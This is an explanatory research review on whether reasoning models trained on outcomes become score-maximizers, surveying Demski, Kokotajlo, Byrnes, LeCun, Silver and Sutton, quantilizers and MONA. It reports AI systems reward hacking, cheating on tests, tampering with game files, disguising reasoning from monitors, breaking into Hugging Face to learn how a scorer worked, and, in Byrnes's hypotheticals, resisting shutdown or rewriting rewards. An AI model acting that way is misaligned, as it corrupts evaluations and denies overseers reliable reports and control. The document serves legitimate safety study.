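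Checking a proof cannot show that the formal statement means what its author intended. DeepMind found statements in the original miniF2F that were false, and others whose assumptions contradicted each other. A prover can derive anything from contradictory assumptions, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof. Mistranslated problems did little harm in AlphaProof's training, but a mistranslation would matter to a mathematician who relied on the result. For the Olympiads of 2024 and 2025, DeepMind and Harmonic both had people write the formal statements.

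## Whether reasoning models bring back the maximizer problem, 2024–2026

Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about machines that compare plans against a fixed goal, and the language models of 2022 and 2023 did not seem to work that way. They were trained to predict human-written text, then trained further to be helpful. Millidge classed such networks as amortized optimizers, which tend to stay close to the behaviour in their training data. Many researchers came to think the maximizer was a poor model of the AI that companies were building. OpenAI's o1, which learned from whether its answers were right, reopened the question of whether the maximizer was a good model.

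GPT-4 had done much to weaken the older picture of AI as a maximizer. If asked for a plan to make paperclips, it doesn't suggest turning the solar system into paperclips, and it doesn't count exterminating all life as a cure for cancer. Both examples come from *o1 is a bad idea* (Demski, 2024), a November post by Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who had worked at MIRI. He thought language models had brought informal human concepts into a computer without anyone having to define them, and that these models do roughly what they appear to be doing.

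A commenter replied that MIRI had never expected an AI to misunderstand its instructions. Yudkowsky had argued that a superhuman AI would know what people meant and not care. Demski more or less agreed with Yudkowsky, but he had often used examples of such misunderstanding himself, and he would have expected it to be harder to build a system that understands requests and acts on them as well as GPT-4 does. He still thought that more capable systems would know human values without sharing them.

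Demski also doubted that these learned concepts would remain reliable under strong optimization. A rough concept of helpfulness may work well until something searches for cases where it fails, as the adversaries did with KataGo.

### Demski's argument

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, write the simplified objective of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as

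J(θ) = average of f(y, y*),

where θ stands for the model's weights and f is the program that checks its answer y against the known answer y*. Nothing in the formula depends on how the model arrived at y. Suppose that f runs a piece of code on 20 test cases. A program that simply prints the 20 expected outputs scores as well as one that solves the problem. A model trained only to imitate people would rarely write such a program, because people rarely do. A model trained on J(θ) has a reason to write it whenever it is easier than the real solution. This is Demski's first objection to o1: training on outcomes brings back the need to specify exactly what counts as success.

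Demski's second objection concerns the chain of thought. When GPT-4 reasons step by step, the text helps because the model reads it back as ordinary language, and nobody has trained it to use the text in a more sophisticated way. Training like o1's reinforces any text that leads to better answers, whether the reasoning is sound or certain words put the network into a useful state for reasons no reader could see. Demski feared that a model could end up with a private language. He quoted AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's remark that you can tell the reinforcement learning is working properly when models stop thinking in English.

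### Readable reasoning and Kokotajlo's ordering

One commenter thought that models trained to reason out loud might be safer than larger networks that solve the same problems in a single pass, because a monitor can check the steps that a reasoning model has to write out. This would hold only if the reasoning stays faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reaches its answer.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, answered that it depends on the alternative. He ranked four designs from safest to least safe:

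1. A pretrained model with a little training on human preferences, inside a program that prompts it many times and combines the results.
2. A model trained to write long chains of thought, with measures to keep them faithful.
3. The same model without those measures, so that its text turns into a specialized shorthand.
4. A model that reasons in its internal activity and does not have to write anything down.

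He expected the designs to rank in the reverse order for capability, so companies would keep moving down the list. In his view, faithful reasoning lets developers see when a model's aims have come out wrong and try again, but it does not itself improve those aims. He hoped research could keep the industry at the second design for some time, possibly until AGI.

One safeguard for the second design is a paraphraser, a separate model that rewrites each step in different words before the reasoning continues. The rewriting should destroy any signal hidden in the original wording. Demski thought this could work only if the paraphraser varied everything except the meaning. He saw little use in rewarding a model for writing clearly, because text that looks clear can still contain a hidden pattern.

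The evidence since then partly supports both men. Chains of thought have remained readable enough to reveal a good deal of misconduct. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had access to the raw reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, because such training would pressure the model to hide its intentions. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review published by MIRI, Rogero (2026) reports that when developers build a monitor of the reasoning into the training signal, models can learn to disguise their reasoning and keep cheating.

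Reading a model's written reasoning also misses some cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports tests of two versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training. Written reasoning about the grader, the automated process that scores the model's output, appeared in 30–32% of transcripts, but 39–42% ended in an action aimed at the grader, so some of these actions came with no such reasoning. The paper also cites Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned it. Current practice therefore seems to fall between Kokotajlo's second and third designs. The written reasoning is useful evidence about what a model is doing, but reading it doesn't fix a badly specified reward.

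### Dense and sparse feedback

Another commenter expected instrumental goals to stay weak as long as feedback is dense. A model has little room for detours when it receives feedback at every step, but it can take any route to the goal if feedback comes only at the end. Demski agreed with the principle but thought that o1 was moving the wrong way, from the dense feedback of ordinary chat training towards the sparse feedback of chess. The commenter then clarified that he had meant far sparser feedback, for goals that take one to ten years with no reward along the way. He argued that such training would need so much time and computation that other systems would win first.

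In Demski's sense of the word, he was right about the direction. Imitation gives a model a target for each token, so a text of 10,000 tokens provides 10,000 targets, while R1-Zero got its accuracy reward once, at the end of an answer. In the commenter's sense, no reasoning model has yet tested the claim. He also allowed for local instrumental goals tied to the training task, and expected a drive for power only if the task rewarded it.

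Alparslan and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model express more instrumental goals. They gave the same 76 prompts to 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. The prompts cover behaviour such as a model evading shutdown, copying itself to other machines and pretending to be aligned. GPT-4o judged whether each response contained reasoning of that kind.

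| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 19 of 76 | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferred and rejected answers | 29 of 76 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 of 76 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 of 76 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 of 76 | 11.8% |

Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The peak is the least certain figure, because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of responses at that point, compared with 88% for the final model. The decline is better supported, and preliminary results for a 32-billion-parameter model show a similar drop, from 35.5% to 22.4%. However, the researchers cut off every response at 1,024 tokens. Chains of thought tend to grow longer during reinforcement learning, so some later responses may have been cut off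 before they reached anything that would count.

These results are evidence against the simple prediction that training on outcomes steadily makes a model talk more about power and survival. They are weaker evidence about what a model would do with tools, because the benchmark measures only what the model writes.

### How firmly the pretrained prior holds

A third reply to Demski was that o1 still relies on what it learned from human text, for example to decide where to go next when it backtracks, and that it would need a great deal of training data to move far from what it learned there. The commenter could imagine this happening in mathematics, where programs can check answers, but thought that less data would be available for more ambitious goals.

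A small calculation shows when a prior gives way. Suppose that a model can either work honestly or exploit a flaw in the grader. Before training it picks the exploit once in 1,000 attempts. The exploit always earns a reward of 1, while honest work succeeds only some of the time, and the model cannot improve at it. If training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the prior, the best policy gives each approach a probability proportional to

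prior × e^(average reward / β).

The share of exploits then depends on both β and the difficulty of the task:

| Honest work succeeds | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.1% | 0.3% | 96% |
| 60% of the time | 0.1% | 5% | over 99.9% |
| 30% of the time | 0.2% | 52% | over 99.9% |

A strong penalty keeps the model close to its prior on all tasks, while a moderate one does so only on easy tasks. Rogero reports a similar pattern from a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, in which models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions. R1-Zero's penalty (β = 0.001) offered little such protection, though real training stops long before it reaches the formula's optimal policy.

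The prior also limits which answers the model produces, and training can strengthen only what appears in them. The penalty doesn't capture this effect. Among the roughly 5.3 million answers that R1-Zero wrote, a trick with a probability of one in 1,000 would have appeared about 5,300 times, while one with a probability of one in a trillion would almost certainly never have appeared unless training had first made some part of it more common. Pretraining is therefore a better defence against elaborate schemes than against shortcuts that programmers already know.

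How long this defence lasts depends on where a model's ability comes from. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Steven Byrnes (2026) says a system can either search for actions that achieve its goals or imitate skilled people. Byrnes believes that today's language models get nearly all their ability from imitation, and that this is why they aren't ruthless. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he grants that Claude's apparent niceness is some evidence in favour of current models, and holds that pretraining is safer than reinforcement learning.

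Byrnes doesn't expect imitation to be enough for superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years, then checking whether they have built up a new science, as humanity did. He argues that errors would pile up if the models kept whatever new ideas seemed right, so selection would have to depend on whether the ideas work. Over the centuries, the influence of pretraining would fade.

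A commenter objected that people also select ideas by their consequences, yet their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. A model that imitated the whole human process of discovery might inherit both the selection and the instincts. Byrnes answered that language models can imitate a person before and after a month of study, but not the learning in between, at least not in a way that would carry over to a new subject. Experiments could disprove this claim. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* raises a different doubt about the prior. The training data contains no examples of a superintelligent AI, so a model that becomes one through reinforcement learning has to extrapolate how its character would behave.

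### Why chess programs stay on the board

The commenter who trusted in dense feedback also pointed out that chess programs have been superhuman for years without seeking power outside the game. Demski replied that chess is a closed world, while language models deal with the real one. An equally skilful planner there could find instrumental goals that matter to people.

In an experiment published in 2025, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to beat a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game, so the models could do more than make chess moves. Reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, often interfered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine, for instance by changing the stored position. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

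The result undermines the reply about chess programs. Stockfish has never edited a game file, but it has no way to do so, so its record doesn't show what a planner with wider options would do. The result is weaker evidence that reasoning models optimize a score, because a model told to win may have interpreted the instruction as allowing tampering. Changing a file is also not the same as acquiring power.

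### Cheating on tests and tasks

A system can also earn a high score in an unintended way without aiming at the score. In 2026 several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. Rogero recounts that OpenAI traced the habit to a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. Training strengthened the habit, and newer models learned it from older models' answers. An earlier image classifier, trained without reinforcement learning, learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognizing which hospital had taken the X-ray. There is no sign that either system had an idea of the score.

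Cheating by coding agents is harder to attribute to habit alone, because it often takes several deliberate steps. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On METR's usual setup, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model before it. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

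This made it nearly impossible to measure what the model can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how one counts the cheating:

| Attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
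| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The figure in the first row may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if it had tried.

Misunderstanding explains some cheating but not all of it. METR notes that a task's wording can affect how often models cheat. But in its 2025 tests, which Rogero reproduces, models cheated in 80% of attempts with the original instructions and still did so in 80% when also asked not to cheat. The rate was 95% when METR asked them to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. Some models mention such an instruction in their reasoning and then ignore it.

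Other figures are more ambiguous. The software company Cursor had a second model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a programming benchmark. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. That invalidates the benchmark result, but many programmers would also look up an existing fix. Studies also disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for the GPT models. A second study found the same except for Claude, and a third found that more capable models cheat less.

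In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. According to Rogero, models that had learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

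The most successful remedy was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. A pure score maximizer would gain as much from cheating with this permission as without it, so it would have no reason to behave differently elsewhere. The remedy's success suggests that the damage came from what the model associated with cheating, perhaps being the kind of system that breaks rules. Sabotage and deception did not raise the score in these cases, so the pursuit of a fixed objective is not the best explanation for them. Researchers do not yet understand why the remedy works, and some have found gaps in it.

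Some agents state that they are pursuing the score. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while taking a security test. METR and Redwood Research found that the most common reason the agents gave was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it, as Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. These stated reasons are evidence only to the extent that the agents' reasoning is faithful, and they do not show how an agent came to have such an aim. METR wants independent investigators to examine, among other questions, whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

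### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to test for such an aim without relying on what a model says. A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend will act alike as long as grader and developers agree. The researchers therefore made the model believe that they disagree. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If G is the grader, D the developers and R the rate of some behaviour f, the test measures

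R(G prefers f, D opposes it) − R(G opposes f, D prefers it).

A positive number means the model's response favors what the grader prefers. The documents describe only what each side prefers, not how AI models respond, so the model cannot copy its response from them.

In one task a model has promised its supervisor to be honest, and can finish the work only by breaking that promise. The researchers tried this on two checkpoints from a training run of o3 that aimed purely at capability:

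| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing the task | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before reading any documents. Its honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted.

The researchers found a similar but less uniform trend when they averaged 14 coding tests on matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference over those of users, leadership and an invented European law. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leadership and the law against one another, so it is unlikely that the later checkpoints were just more suggestible. To check the method, the team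 trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified each version's target. Another version, trained to reward hack, shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce a model that aims at the score. It also bears on the dispute between Turner and Gwern, because these models, unlike a Go program, could choose what the grader rewards over what the developers want. In this run, training moved a model towards the kind of reward-seeking that Turner had not expected. However, the checkpoints had no safety training, so they are not the o3 that people used, and most of the tests involved programming. The method also does not show whether a model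 seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues treat the tendency as varying with the setting, so a model may follow its grader when it writes code and behave differently in conversation.

### Four systems and the premises of the argument

The maximizer argument depends on a fixed objective that leaves something out, a procedure that compares plans by that objective, and plans that can affect the wider world. The systems descended from AlphaGo meet different combinations of these conditions.

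| System | Where the objective is stored | Are options compared against it at run time? | How open is the set of actions? | What holds the system near its prior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | In the rules for finished games, and in a value network for unfinished ones | Yes, by tree search | Legal moves only | A bonus for likely moves, which fades as the search grows |
| AlphaProof | In Lean's proof checker, and in a network that estimates the steps left | Yes, by tree search | Any tactic that Lean accepts | The network writes the candidate tactics and weights them |
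| Reward-guided text search | In a separate reward model | Yes, by best-of-n, beam search or tree search | Any text, usually with no direct effect outside the program | The language model writes all the candidates, and their number is limited |
| Reasoning agents | In the grader during training; afterwards only in the instructions and, perhaps, in the weights | Not by any program, though the model may weigh options in its chain of thought | Any command that its tools allow | Pretraining, and in some training runs a small KL penalty |

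AlphaZero fully meets the condition about comparing plans. It is safe because its moves affect only the board and winning is all anyone wants from it. AlphaProof is much the same, but its output is checked more strictly. The audit of compiled proofs showed that provers of this type will exploit a gap in the checking program, but the only result is a false proof.

Search over text fits the maximizer argument more closely in one respect, because it selects directly for a learned score with known errors. Over-optimizing that score is the maximizer problem on a small scale. It results only in strange or wrong solutions to mathematics problems, because the search can only choose among texts.

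Reasoning agents are the first systems in this line to meet the maximizer argument's assumptions about what a system knows and can affect. They can run code, use networks and interfere with their own tests, and they know a great deal about the world, including how developers train and grade models. The argument's assumption about an objective is more doubtful. No programmer wrote one into the finished agent, and the evidence from o3 suggests a tendency that grew with training and may depend on the setting, rather than a goal that the model pursues everywhere. These agents also compare plans more loosely than a tree search does, because they do it in text that they may abandon or misjudge.

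Developers can combine the last two rows. OpenAI had used a learned score to choose among 1,000 of o1's answers to a mathematics problem. If the same procedure were used to choose among an agent's plans, it would meet all three conditions: a fixed score, an explicit comparison and actions in the world. It could choose only among plans the agent proposed, but further training on the highest-scoring plans could make a rare harmful plan more common.

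## Proposals to build planners with explicit objectives, 2022–2026

A reasoning agent's goals come from training rather than a written specification, so researchers have to infer them from what the agent does. Some prominent researchers want to return to systems that, like AlphaZero, keep the objective in a separate module and search for actions that score well on it, but to have them act in the real world. Yann LeCun thinks such systems would be easier to control than language models. David Silver and Richard Sutton think such systems could discover things that no person knows. Steven Byrnes expects powerful AI to work roughly this way, but he argues that nobody has yet found an objective that would be safe for it to optimize.

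### LeCun's objective-driven design

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he set out his design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022). The system estimates the current state of the world, s(0), and considers a sequence of actions a(0), a(1) and so on. A learned world model, Pred, predicts the state that follows each action. A cost module, C, gives each state a number, which is higher for worse states. The planner looks for the actions that minimize

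C(s(0)) + C(s(1)) + … + C(s(T)), where s(t+1) = Pred(s(t), a(t)).

A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so this is close to what MuZero does. But MuZero's model learns to predict the rewards of one game, while LeCun's would learn how the world works, mostly by observing it, for example on video. The cost module would then score the states the model predicts, so a user could change the goal without retraining the model. Because all the parts are differentiable, the planner can calculate how a small change in any action would affect the total cost and gradually improve the whole plan, so it doesn't have to grow a tree.

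Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes two parts of the cost module. Programmers fix the intrinsic cost, which measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the machine or the violation of a built-in rule. A trainable critic predicts future intrinsic cost and is therefore a value function. LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost to be unchangeable so that the system could not drift towards bad behaviour. In slides from April of that year, LeCun (2022) also proposed training a policy to produce the planner's actions directly, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learns from its search.

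LeCun has since called the approach objective-driven AI. He argues that it is safer because the guardrails are part of the objective. A language model refuses a harmful request because training has made refusal likely, and an unusual prompt may get around that. LeCun's planner would count the cost of breaking a rule in every plan before it acted. Suppose a robot has to carry coffee across a crowded room, with these invented costs:

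| Plan | Coffee not delivered | Energy used | Danger to people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the crowd | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Around the crowd | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The robot goes around, and rewording the request cannot remove the danger column. But if the cost module put the danger of the direct route at 1 instead of 20, that route's total cost would be only 2 and the robot would take it. The guardrail works only if the world model predicts the collision and the cost module rates it as harmful. Jinke He and colleagues tested MuZero and found that its model was less accurate for actions it seldom took. A planner searching for lower-cost plans may well choose such actions.

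Working versions have had much simpler objectives. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 (2025) on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects by minimizing the difference between the predicted state and a picture of the goal, an objective that includes nothing about people's welfare. LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to develop AI that plans with world models. A Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)*, lists AMI Labs among the companies pursuing superintelligence that are attracting hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

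### Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI trained on human data is running out of useful examples and is unlikely to get far beyond what people already know. They want agents that plan with a world model and learn for months or years from the results of their own actions. They want the reward to come from measured consequences, not from an expert's opinion of an untried action. For example, a report from someone who ate a cake is better evidence of how it tastes than an expert's opinion of the recipe. An agent rewarded according to experts' opinions also can't learn a strategy whose merits those experts fail to see.

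A single measurement, such as profit or steps walked, would make a poor goal for a general assistant. Silver and Sutton therefore propose a neural network that combines many measurements to suit the user's request. In a simplified form, the reward would be

r = w(1) · x(1) + w(2) · x(2) + … + w(n) · x(n),

where each x is a measurement and each w is its weight. The agent learns to maximize r, while a second process adjusts the weights to increase the user's satisfaction. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might begin by giving most of the weight to steps. If the user then complains of exhaustion, it could shift some of that weight to sleep. A small amount of human feedback would in this way direct a large amount of learning.

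Silver and Sutton say that this would often let people correct a bad reward by trial and error. If an agent began making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They expect two further safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it was upsetting people and change its behaviour, and the time real experiments take might slow AI's improvement of itself. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees perfect alignment and that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. Moving away from human ways of thinking may make the agents harder to interpret. Even so, they look forward to agents that discover more efficient, non-human languages for their reasoning, the change that Demski and Kokotajlo feared.

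The proposal is only a few paragraphs long. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't explain which observations should become rewards, or which should take priority when two conflict.

Silver left Google DeepMind in late 2025 to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reported that he was raising about $1 billion and quoted his aim of building an "endlessly learning superintelligence". According to Welingelichte Kringen, the company later raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, from investors including Nvidia, Google and a British state fund for AI. In a 2025 DeepMind podcast, Silver had repeated the argument about paperclips and said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe would take an enormous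 amount of research.

### Byrnes's objections

LeCun suggested that the intrinsic cost might include hunger, pain and curiosity, along with social drives such as enjoying praise and disliking human pain. Byrnes argues in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that a robot built to avoid a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply, in case people decide not to recharge it. Leaving out hunger would not be enough, he argues, because a system trying to design a better solar cell would also find the task easier if nobody could switch it off. Designers might have to keep curiosity, because a system may need it to learn at all.

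The social drives are supposed to counteract this, but someone has to write them in code. LeCun described them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes proposed one possible version. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether it is in their company, whether they are happy, whether they are praising it and whether anyone is in pain. A network learns to predict the combined score, with pain counting against it, and programmers freeze the network and put it in the cost module. An AI that strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin might get the highest score, because the people would be present, apparently happy, grateful and free of pain.

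The frozen network must accurately score scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic must accurately score plans unlike any that the system has carried out. The planner makes both harder because its search can over-optimize a learned score, as search over text does.

Byrnes's version may not be what LeCun intended. A commenter pointed out that LeCun's cost module would receive the world model's internal representation of a scene, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help the network generalize, but thought people would struggle to label such representations correctly. The world model also keeps learning, so the meaning of the numbers it passes to the cost module could change while the module stays fixed. Another commenter proposed slowing the world model's learning, perhaps so much that it changes little over five years, so that the cost module and people's understanding of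 the system could keep up, but this would sacrifice much of the system's ability to learn.

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, applies the same test to Silver and Sutton's proposal. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts hours of sleep, the agent can drug the user, and if it counts marks in a Spanish exam, the agent can bribe the examiner. The agent could also raise the user's measured satisfaction by threatening the user. Byrnes sees little benefit in adjusting the weights because he thinks every setting rewards something dangerous. He supports this with examples rather than a proof, and the examples assume a planner far more capable than any that exists.

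He also doubts that people could correct the reward in time. Today, developers who see an agent misbehave can switch it off, change the reward and retrain it. A sufficiently good planner would foresee this and try to prevent it, perhaps by hiding what it was doing. The agent uses its value function to evaluate a plan before acting, and the reward corrects that function only afterwards. By then the agent may have already copied itself to another machine or rewritten the reward.

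Byrnes expected ordinary corrections to keep working for language models. In a reply to a comment, he called o3's dishonesty a minor problem that companies would fix very soon. METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any earlier public model suggests that he was too optimistic. The finding also gives some support to his broader doubts about trial and error, although he was writing about agents that, unlike today's language models, get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning.

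In the Alignment Forum discussion of Byrnes's post, a commenter argued that an agent rewarded when someone presses a button would, once it was clever enough, bypass the button and connect the wires behind it. Byrnes thought it might not, because the agent would judge this plan by its present values, which favour pressing the button, much as a person can understand how an addictive drug works and still refuse it. This is close to Turner's view that training on reward need not produce a desire for reward. Byrnes's argument offers little reassurance, since the agent might still seize the button and keep people away from it.

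In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked whether the threat from AI was a property of AIs, which don't yet exist, or something that people project onto them. The headline of Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) attributes a similar view to him. Byrnes replied that Sutton is willing to reason about how future agents will learn, and can reason about what they will want in the same way. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, because some people are both very capable and kind. But nobody knows how the brain's reward system produces kindness, and Byrnes has been working on that question for years.

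### Quantilizers

If nobody can write a safe objective, designers could limit how hard a system optimizes an imperfect one. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed a way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as those a human worker might take. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability.

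If the trusted distribution gives an action a probability p(a), the quantilizer's probability Q(a) is either zero or at most p(a)/q. For any harm h(a) that is never negative, it follows that

Σ Q(a) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a) · h(a).

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or where the score is wrong. As q approaches zero, the quantilizer approaches a maximizer and the bound grows without limit.

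A KL penalty protects less well against a rare exploit than a quantilizer does. In the earlier example of a model that could cheat its grader, a weak penalty let cheating rise from 0.1% to 96%, even on tasks where honest work usually succeeded. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would cheat at most 1% of the time. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, since it can make an answer at most n times as likely. But the best of 10 samples beats about 91% of the distribution on average, while the quantilizer's answer beats 95%.

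One drawback is that a quantilizer rarely does anything its trusted source would almost never do. DeepMind put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 at about one in 10,000, so a quantilizer built on human moves, with q = 0.1, would play it at most once in 1,000 games that reached that position. Long tasks are also difficult, because ten choices in a row, each with q = 0.1, could make a harmful sequence up to 10 billion times as likely. Applying the method once to complete plans restores the tenfold limit but requires a trusted source of complete plans. Even that limit is reassuring only if the source is very safe, because a 1% risk of disaster could become 10%.

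### MONA

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried limiting how far ahead an agent's training looks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe the method in *MONA* (2025), which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for rewards that arrive later. MONA trains each step only on

r(t) + approval(t),

where r(t) is the immediate reward and the approval comes from an overseer who judges whether the step is likely to prove useful. The overseer thinks about the future, but the agent gets no credit for how things actually turn out.

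In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed. If its programs passed strict tests 60% of the time and trivial ones every time, ordinary training would favour trivial tests. If an overseer gave strict tests an approval of 0.9 and trivial ones 0.1, MONA would favour strict tests, regardless of how the program did later. In the experiment, ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were easier to pass, which raised its reward without making its programs correct. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this, and its programs were correct more often.

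In a second experiment, a model reviewed loan applications in two steps, and the grader was biased by a personal detail that the first step was not supposed to pass on. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the detail in its text so that the second step could use it. The third experiment used a simple grid, where an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera and push in more boxes for extra reward, while the MONA agent pushed in only one. In all three tasks the researchers knew beforehand what cheating would look like, and the language-model tasks had only two steps, so the results provide little evidence about long projects.

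MONA also does not prevent some kinds of cheating. Writing a program that just prints the expected answers takes a single step, so the overseer has to catch it. If the overseer approves steps because similar ones led to high rewards before, the incentive for multi-step schemes returns.

The MONA agents collected less of the measured reward than the ordinary ones, as the researchers intended. The larger drawback is that an agent can't learn a plan whose value its overseer doesn't foresee. For example, commentators first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake, and if they had been the overseers, MONA would have trained AlphaGo not to play it. Byrnes pointed out that Silver and Sutton see such plans as a benefit, while Silver's colleagues at DeepMind saw them as a danger. He thinks both views are right and that MONA is too limiting to produce general AI.
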